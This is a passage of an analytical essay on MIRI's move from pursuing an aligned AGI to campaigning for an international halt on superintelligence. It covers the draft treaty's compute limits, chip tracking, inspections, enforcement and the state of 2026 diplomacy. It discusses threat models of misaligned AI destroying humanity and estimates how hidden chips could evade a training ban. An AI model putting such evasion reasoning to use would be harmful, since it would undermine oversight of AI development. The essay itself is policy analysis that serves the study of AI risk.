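This is the x of the logistic curve that Yudkowsky used to describe how projects succeed. Measured this way, a tiny gain in a very low probability can count as much as a large gain near 50 per cent, so someone who thinks defeat is nearly certain can still see their work as substantial progress. The measure doesn't affect a choice between two plans with known chances of success, because the plan with the higher probability also has the higher log odds.

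Ladish accepted the aim for the sake of argument, but he found the framing depressing and didn't expect it to help him raise anyone's chances. His title comes from card games, where a losing player "plays to their outs" by assuming that the few cards that could still win them the game will turn up.

The date and the title confused many readers. Bensinger explained that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. He added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to be so pessimistic. Staff views had differed in a survey he ran about a year earlier, in which five MIRI researchers put the risk that AI would ruin humanity's future at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

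According to Bensinger, MIRI's leaders had become less sure what anyone should do, and had come to think survival was more likely if people in the field spoke more candidly. MIRI also released Yudkowsky's 2017 document on adequate projects that May for this reason. The candour was still meant mostly to help research. Bensinger thought at the time that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do, even though Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had a direction they wanted to pursue themselves.

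In *AGI Ruin*, published in June, Yudkowsky gave two arguments that bear on the 2017 plan. In one, he expected that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could. Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, smaller and smaller groups would gain this ability. If every large developer held back, that would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

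Yudkowsky gave this as a reason people can't simply decide not to build AGI. But the exception he allowed is very close to what he asked governments for nine months later.

In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi agreed that the argument depends heavily on rivals catching up fast, because people would then have to solve alignment quickly as well as on the first attempt. He found it plausible that rivals would catch up that fast, but was not confident. The leads on Epoch AI's index, typically about seven weeks, have since supported Yudkowsky on this point, at least for systems short of AGI.

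His other argument was that no project was able to carry out anything like the 2017 scenario. He wrote that a world on course to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier, and that the people in charge would be looking for flaws in it themselves. Instead, he argued, most organisations had no plan, and he saw gaping holes in every plan he knew of.

### 2023: a public that listened

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a much wider audience became interested in AI. Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023. In March he wrote an article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*, in response to an open letter that called for a pause. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement that countries would enforce, although he had ruled out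 any such measure eighteen months earlier.

His reasons were familiar, but he had previously spoken mostly to people who might do the work better, and he was now addressing people who could stop it. In the passage Slashdot (2023) quoted, he wrote that there was no plan, that AI was becoming capable far faster than researchers were learning to align or even understand it, and that the whole field would have to shut down tomorrow if it had to meet the engineering standards for a bridge.

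The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. It also alarmed some people who shared his concern about AI. One reader understood him to want governments to commit in advance to military strikes on countries that allowed powerful AI, even nuclear-armed ones.

That spring, Yudkowsky said in a TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*) that he had started working on alignment two decades earlier so that humanity would be less rushed later. "I consider myself to have failed", he said. He made a "wild guess" that AI would surpass humanity after at most two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

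### The ranking reverses

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023, explained its new strategy in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would try to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It would also explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support that aim, and continue some research at a lower priority.

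Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope for policy because its public communication had gone better than expected. The release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contributed to the pessimism. Some MIRI staff had not expected such impressive models, and now thought it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic advances.

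Politicians and the public, by contrast, had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent machine learning researchers, had spoken publicly about it. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

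This is good evidence that people were willing to listen, but weaker evidence that they would agree to a halt. The company heads who signed the statement went on building more capable models. A senator can take the risk seriously and still conclude that his country should build the technology first, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2021.

Bourgon also admitted that until recently MIRI had "much more hope" in some solution that used aligned AI, even though researchers had made so little progress toward one, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. MIRI had thought both options unlikely, and agreement between governments the less likely of the two. It did not give this explanation in 2017, when it went straight from the goal of ending the acute risk period to the technology that would do it.

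MIRI still thought a treaty unlikely in 2024. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. Some invented figures show how the ranking of the two routes could reverse without anyone becoming optimistic, assuming the routes are separate.

| Year | Chance through aligned AGI | Chance through a treaty | Total |
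|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 2022 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Here the treaty becomes the better hope, but humanity's overall chances are much worse than in 2017. Those chances improve a little between 2022 and 2024, consistent with Bourgon's remark that the situation looked slightly less bleak than a year before. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) made the same qualification, saying it was more hopeful about intergovernmental agreements "relatively speaking".

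### How long MIRI thought it had

In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. Most expected it in under ten years. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with a single answer of 52 years accounting for much of the difference. MIRI did not report how many people answered, but if ten did, the other nine averaged about 10.4 years.

A median of nine years points to 2032. In 2017 MIRI's researchers thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. Their forecasts had therefore probably shortened, although the group and the definition of AGI may also have changed. In 2021 Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent and wrote that he would not be very shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink of AGI.

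Nine years is also a short time to negotiate and enforce a treaty among the major powers. But a successful treaty would halt work toward AGI, whereas alignment research that was only half finished when AGI arrived would not have delayed it. This is a good reason for someone who expects AGI soon to prefer the treaty, provided both have some chance of success.

### Dissent inside MIRI

In a note to the 2024 update, "Lisa" objected to the new strategy. This is evidently Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanked for her comments. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation. In the longer term, she thought MIRI was better suited to research than most organisations, and should keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people to do experiments.

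She wanted much of this research to support regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements in a scientifically sound way. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks than from new regulation within one to three years.

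Thiergart's point about what MIRI does well shows a gap in the case for the new strategy. Even if a treaty is the more likely route to survival, a small organisation should care about how much its own work adds. Suppose a year of MIRI's work could raise either the chance of a treaty from 3 to 3.01 per cent or the chance of a technical solution from 1 to 1.02 per cent. Technical research would then be the better use of the year. MIRI argued that policy had become more promising, but published no comparison of this kind.

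MIRI moved partway toward her position. It built up a technical governance team, which studied questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. This research supported policy, but MIRI aimed it more at an international halt than at the industry standards she had in mind.

### 2024 to 2026: a book and a campaign

At the end of 2024 MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but didn't know how many of its research donors would also fund a campaign. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical.

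In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They made no exception for careful developers, because in their view no developer today understands its systems well enough. In the 2017 account, by contrast, it mattered a great deal who the builder was.

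The book became a bestseller, and MIRI reported that several members of Congress had called it valuable to their thinking. MIRI conceded that it was too early to judge the book's effect and that nobody knew how much of the interest would lead to action.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By then it had about seven full-time communications staff, and its governance team had drafted an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. For 2026 it expected to spend around $8 million, produce less new material, and do more to help other people warn their audiences. It also planned to turn its broad proposals into detailed legislative steps that politicians could take up.

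### What explains the change?

MIRI says it began to campaign for a halt because it learned something about the public, and the dates fit that account well. The most obvious explanation, the failure of its research, explains why MIRI stopped concentrating on research but not why it began to campaign. Yudkowsky had already given up on the programme when he was asked about a public campaign in September 2021, and he thought it would probably backfire. His main doubt was whether frightened people would react sensibly. The response to ChatGPT and to his own appearances, which came between that answer and the new strategy, was evidence about how they would react.

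Yudkowsky and Soares had formed most of their technical pessimism before ChatGPT existed, so newer evidence explains only part of it. GPT-4 mainly made them think less time was left.

The 2017 plan may also have been a long shot from the start, and MIRI may simply have stopped hoping for it. MIRI wrote that year that no project met its conditions. In 2014, the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5 per cent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger later recalled that Soares's estimate rose to double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important figures in AI impressed him with their cooperative spirit, and fell again when politics worsened and those people seemed less competent than he had thought. So MIRI had favoured one of several unlikely routes, and lost hope in it while another began to look a little better.

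A MIRI staff member's comment on the 2024 update supports this reading. The staff member says that if people could easily use AI for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, and only goals like CEV were hard, their first priority would still be a plan to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. They would not reduce that plan's chances at all to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree on monitoring large computing clusters. On this view, the 2017 reasoning still holds, and MIRI rejects its conclusion because it no longer believes that anyone can align a task AGI in time.

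MIRI's whole change of strategy therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and several readers thought MIRI was too sure. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. A field can be stuck for reasons that one new idea would remove. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because they all assumed that absolute rest existed, and Einstein made rapid progress once he dropped that assumption. But this example gives no reason to expect such an idea in alignment within nine years, and MIRI had to choose a strategy without knowing whether one would come.

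Wei Dai saw a pattern. He thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and was now probably overconfident that nobody could. His own estimates were a 50 per cent chance of losing most of the future's value through a failure of alignment, and another 50 per cent chance of losing it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. Together these give

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

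or a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Dai considered this more than enough to justify something like a pause, so one can support a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty about alignment.

He also warned that MIRI was risking its credibility. If alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people might stop listening to MIRI about any other danger. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. MIRI's staff agreed. In a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents reduced ten known failures of language models. Results like this make Dai's warning more pressing, because MIRI must now persuade policymakers that such successes don't address the hardest part of the problem.

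Dai preferred to stress other reasons for caution too, including that people could not yet be trusted with godlike powers. The MIRI staff member worried that if governments saw the danger as bad people using AI, they might conclude that good people should hurry to build it first. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry in 2021 as an argument against any public campaign, and by 2024 it had become a reason to choose the campaign's message carefully.

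### Did MIRI discourage the people it needed?

One critic of the new strategy wrote that MIRI had "severely demoralized" many motivated young people who might have worked on alignment, and that convincing people a path is closed is an excellent way to stop them from finding it. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

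A reader who also found MIRI's decision demoralising still defended it. The reader argued that if the solutions are out of reach, it is good for people to know, and that people should do what they think will work rather than pursue something they expect to fail just to trick others into trying. This is a good answer to the suggestion that MIRI should have hidden its pessimism, but it doesn't address Dai's doubt about whether the pessimism is correct. If the pessimism is wrong, every capable person who left the field because of it is a loss.

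MIRI had not told other researchers to stop. It kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022, and helped set up a shared office for other organisations working on AI risk, including Redwood Research. It often referred applicants to Redwood. Nobody has measured how many people MIRI's pessimism drove away from the field or its warnings brought in. The answer also matters to MIRI's plan, because it wants the halt to last until humanity understands these systems far better, which will require researchers.

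## How would a halt do the work once given to an aligned AGI?

A halt is meant to end the acute risk period, as the minimal aligned AGI was in MIRI's 2017 plan. But governments would bring about the halt by agreement, before anyone has an AGI.

A halt changes the order of the work. Under the 2017 plan, developers have to align a powerful system while the danger lasts, in whatever time their lead over other projects gives them. Under a halt, governments deal with the danger first, and researchers work on alignment afterwards without needing a lead, because nobody is allowed to race.

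| | Aligned AGI (2017) | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the acute risk period | A pivotal act with a task-directed AGI | An enforced agreement among states |
| Who has to act | One adequate project | The United States and China, then nearly every other country |
| What they need first | An AGI they can understand and align | The will to stop, and a way to track AI chips |
| Time for alignment research | The length of the project's lead | The length of the halt, perhaps decades |
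| Who can veto further AI development | The AGI's operators | Washington and Beijing |
| Worst failure | The AGI is misaligned | Someone builds a superintelligence anyway |

A halt is technically easier than building an aligned AGI, because inspectors know how to count chips and nobody knows how to align an AGI. It is harder politically, because a treaty needs the consent of rivals, which a project carrying out a pivotal act doesn't need.

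### The off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the thinking of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not of MIRI as a whole. It lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

In the scenario they favour, countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and at some point use it to begin a halt. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence, then takes control of AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little interference. Under "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that goes too far.

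Barnett and Scher rated each scenario on four dangers.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the row for the halt assumes that governments manage to carry one out. Of the strategies rated, the national project most closely resembles MIRI's 2017 account, in that one actor stays ahead, aligns its AI and uses it to shut down the competition. The national project is more ambitious, since it aims for superintelligence rather than a minimal AGI. Still, MIRI's researchers now call a strategy of this general kind "reckless and dangerous".

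An off switch is a smaller request than a halt. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably be safe can still want governments to be able to stop it. It is still a large request, because governments would have to track chips and monitor data centres to build the switch. Barnett and Scher point out that the same monitoring would help against terrorists and rogue states.

A halt may also get harder to carry out over time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by MIRI researchers, compares several plans for stopping or restricting AI. All of them require substantial control over computing power, and most rely on tools still in early development. The paper calls for countries to begin tracking AI hardware soon, because tracking it gets harder with every delay.

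### What the draft agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the draft instead limits the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does.

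| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free to go ahead |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would begin below the level developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They call all their figures best guesses.

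A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above the ban threshold, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

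To enforce these limits, countries have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger group, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

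The number 16 follows from the training limits. On the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them therefore reach the level that needs approval in

10^22 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or just over a week. Reaching the banned level takes 100 times as long, which is two years. A hobbyist won't break the rules by accident, and a cheat with 16 chips would need a lot of patience.

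Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because production depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

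The most unusual part of the draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

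### How countries would check on one another

Inside the declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check whether the results match. They could also restrict the cables to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would obstruct large training runs but permit ordinary use. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

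Checking on research would mean monitoring the people who do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad, along with their family.

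The United States and China would also each gather their own intelligence, and neither would have to take the other's word. Either could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Under this procedure, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because an inspection requires consensus on the agreement's Executive Council and they are its only two members at the start. Each could also reject the proposed inspectors. The other side would be left with its spies, its satellites and whatever it inferred from the refusal. Assurance matters most between these two countries, so a real treaty would need a better rule.

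### Enforcement and withdrawal

If a country or company starts working toward superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate against an action that was necessary and proportionate. Countries that never joined would face the same threat.

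A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chips.

Most of these provisions have precedents in treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues take the precedents to show that governments have accepted such terms before, not that the terms will work here. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI thinks it would not survive a single equivalent failure with superintelligence.

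### When could a halt end?

The draft has no expiry date, though the members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting it to later negotiation, but suggest what they might include:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years, and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence
- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models
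- a single, globally monitored project is ready to continue with due caution

Governments might also insist on answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Soares and Yudkowsky would prefer to leave alignment to cognitively enhanced humans.

The condition about alignment may be hard to meet during a halt. Bensinger expected full alignment to take decades of experience with working AGI systems, and a halt would leave researchers none to learn from. Researchers could still study existing models, and safety work could get exceptions to the training limits, but some alignment problems may appear only in more capable systems. The single global project would presumably be the first to encounter those problems. It would have no competitors, a major improvement on the 2017 plan, but it would still have to succeed on its first attempt.

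Lifting the halt would require the agreement of both the US and Chinese governments. Other countries could only make recommendations. The draft therefore gives the two governments much the same veto that Yudkowsky feared the operators of the first AGI would hold, though governments would be easier to replace. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, because it gives humanity more time but doesn't settle how to use it.

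### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The obvious objection to a halt is that somebody will cheat. Scher and colleagues think large data centres are hard to hide because they are big and draw a lot of power, but that small ones are a real problem. One can use their figures for the H100 to calculate how much computation a hidden group of chips could do in a year.

| Hidden H100s | Training possible in a year | How easy to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
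|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Allowed without monitoring |
| 100 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Easy |

With 100 hidden chips, worth about $3 million, a violator could break the ban within a year, but the resulting model would be on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. Getting well beyond the models of 2025 through computing power alone would take thousands of chips, and hiding that many would carry a serious risk of discovery. The limits on hardware look fairly sound as long as training methods do not improve.

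They haven't been standing still. Historically, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of 10^24 after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

and by then people could train without any approval what the treaty had banned at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone gave roughly two years' worth at once.

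This is why the draft restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Nobody knows whether the restrictions would slow progress to 20 per cent a year, but if they did, the same hundredfold gain would take about 25 years. A halt of several decades would also have to hold against every small group of researchers, and the draft's methods are best suited to catching big teams with many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

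Events since 2025 have made this objection stronger. The draft lets existing models keep running, partly because it wasn't clear in August 2025 that they could do much AI research. By 2026 Chen and colleagues had AI agents devising training methods for safety, and someone could set similar agents to look for cheaper ways to train powerful models. Inspectors would then have to watch what people do with finished models as well as who trains new ones. Scher and colleagues expected this monitoring to be more invasive and didn't know how difficult it would be.

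For the same reason, they reject waiting to stop until AI is visibly dangerous. Once a model exists that can do harm merely by running, a ban on training comes too late. This also limits how long governments can safely spend building an off switch before they use it.

### War and concentrated power

A treaty that permits air strikes could start a war. If China bombed an American data centre because it suspected a secret project, a clause against retaliation would do little to prevent one, particularly if the suspicion was wrong. Scher and colleagues answer that countries already attack programmes they fear, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think explicit rules make such attacks less likely, because everyone knows in advance what will provoke an attack and what steps must come first.

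That argument works better for weak countries than for nuclear powers. Barnett and Scher judged the risk of war to be high in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, and the halt also keeps sabotage as a last resort. The halt should be safer than that scenario, because inspections can correct a false suspicion before anyone acts on it. It would be much less safe if the suspected country could veto the inspection.

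The other fear is tyranny. Governments that track chips, question scientists and ban publications could use the same powers against their critics. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think it is greater without a treaty, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is near. If it is a century away, or impossible, the halt would create surveillance powers to prevent something that wasn't going to happen soon, if at all.

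### What would the delay cost?

A halt would postpone whatever good a superintelligence could do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up benefits and the American lead, and would cost industry money. But they argue that people would keep today's AI and could develop specialised systems for medicine and science, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop.

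The last point is less obvious than it sounds. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as generously as possible, that a successful superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If a halt removed that risk completely, it would save more of the people alive today than it cost only if it lasted less than

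800 million / 60 million ≈ 13 years.

With a 50 per cent risk, the limit rises to about 67 years. The calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, none of whom would live if humanity went extinct. Anyone who gives future generations much weight will accept a very long delay to avoid a small risk. So will anyone who doubts that superintelligence would end disease and ageing soon after it arrived. But a person who cares mainly about those now living, and puts the risk at 10 per cent, has a reasonable case for preferring a short halt to a long one.

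Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades, because leaders can always end it early if alignment research goes well. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Some people think a short halt would be enough because AI could do the research, but Scher and colleagues wouldn't rely on that, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use.

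### If the halt breaks down

A halt that bound only careful people would do more harm than good if everyone else kept developing AGI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want global enforcement, which most calls for restraint by a company or country do not include.

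A global halt can still collapse. Because the draft preserves most chips, a country that broke away openly could start a large training run before others had time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of its present AI and because they trusted monitoring to give enough warning. The draft does let the Executive Council cap chip production to prevent stockpiling during the halt.

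They also describe how leaders who suspect a secret project may have to choose between trusting the agreement and breaking it to build superintelligence first. This would repeat the race of 2017, with governments in place of companies. The world would be better prepared for that race after fifteen years of alignment research than it is today, but if the race came after only two years, the careful developers might have lost their teams and their lead for little benefit.

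### Slowing down is a different proposal

In the autumn of 2026, many people were asking for less than a halt. World leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wanted governments to ban superintelligence at once and not wait for "another warning shot".

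A slowdown only delays superintelligence, while a halt lasts until someone knows how to build it safely. Suppose developers would build it in six years at full speed and alignment research needs 20. At half speed, developers would finish in 12 years, eight years too early. They would have to work at less than a third of full speed, and nobody can choose the right speed without knowing how long alignment will take.

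Slowing down is also much easier to agree to, and it may be enough if alignment needs only a year or two more than it would otherwise get. A treaty that set a fixed limit on computing power but no limit on research would look like a halt, but it would only slow AI progress, because each year's models would get more out of the same computing power.

### Would governments agree?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. But late that year, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for something similar, a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

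Scher and colleagues also sketched how governments might reach the full agreement in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, rule out certain uses and begin to share information. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. Binding limits come only in the third stage, and the full agreement in the fourth. We can use these stages to judge how far the events of 2026 have gone.

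In September, after the heads of AI companies publicly warned of AI's dangers, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. That month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The details of the channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, and Xi said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control.

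The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gave no terms. It added that Washington had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

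These are parts of the first two stages. A hotline and a rule about military decisions don't limit how capable anyone's AI may become, but they are worth having, and the two governments would need some practice at smaller agreements before trying a large one.

Trump told the APEC summit that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. An American president who holds that position can't agree to the third stage.

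Xi has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build up their own abilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He wants cooperation to bring capable AI to more countries, not to halt its development, and this would give inspectors under a halt many more places to watch.

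Other negotiations are discouraging too. In November, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to continue discussions until 2028 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. Most countries supported work toward a treaty, but campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. One campaigner counted this as the fourteenth year of discussion.

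The comparison isn't exact, because armies already find autonomous weapons useful, whereas no country would gain from a superintelligence that killed its own people. A halt could also begin with two governments instead of scores. But both would first have to believe in the danger, and a government that sees superintelligence mainly as a source of wealth and power will treat a ban much as the military powers treated the one proposed in Geneva.

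Public pressure for a treaty is small so far. The week before the Shenzhen summit, about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to demand that Trump and Xi ban superintelligence, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. The organisers announced rallies in about twenty cities. One speaker, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, argued that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would take the lead.

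Scher and colleagues believe that leaders will act once they understand the risk. Trump has now discussed superintelligence with Xi, urged caution about it and promised not to let anyone restrain it, so either he doesn't yet share MIRI's view of the danger or understanding isn't enough. In the meantime, governments could do some of the preparation without agreeing to stop anything. They could find out where the chips are, pay for better ways to monitor them and avoid building secret data centres. A later government that wanted a halt would then have much less to do.
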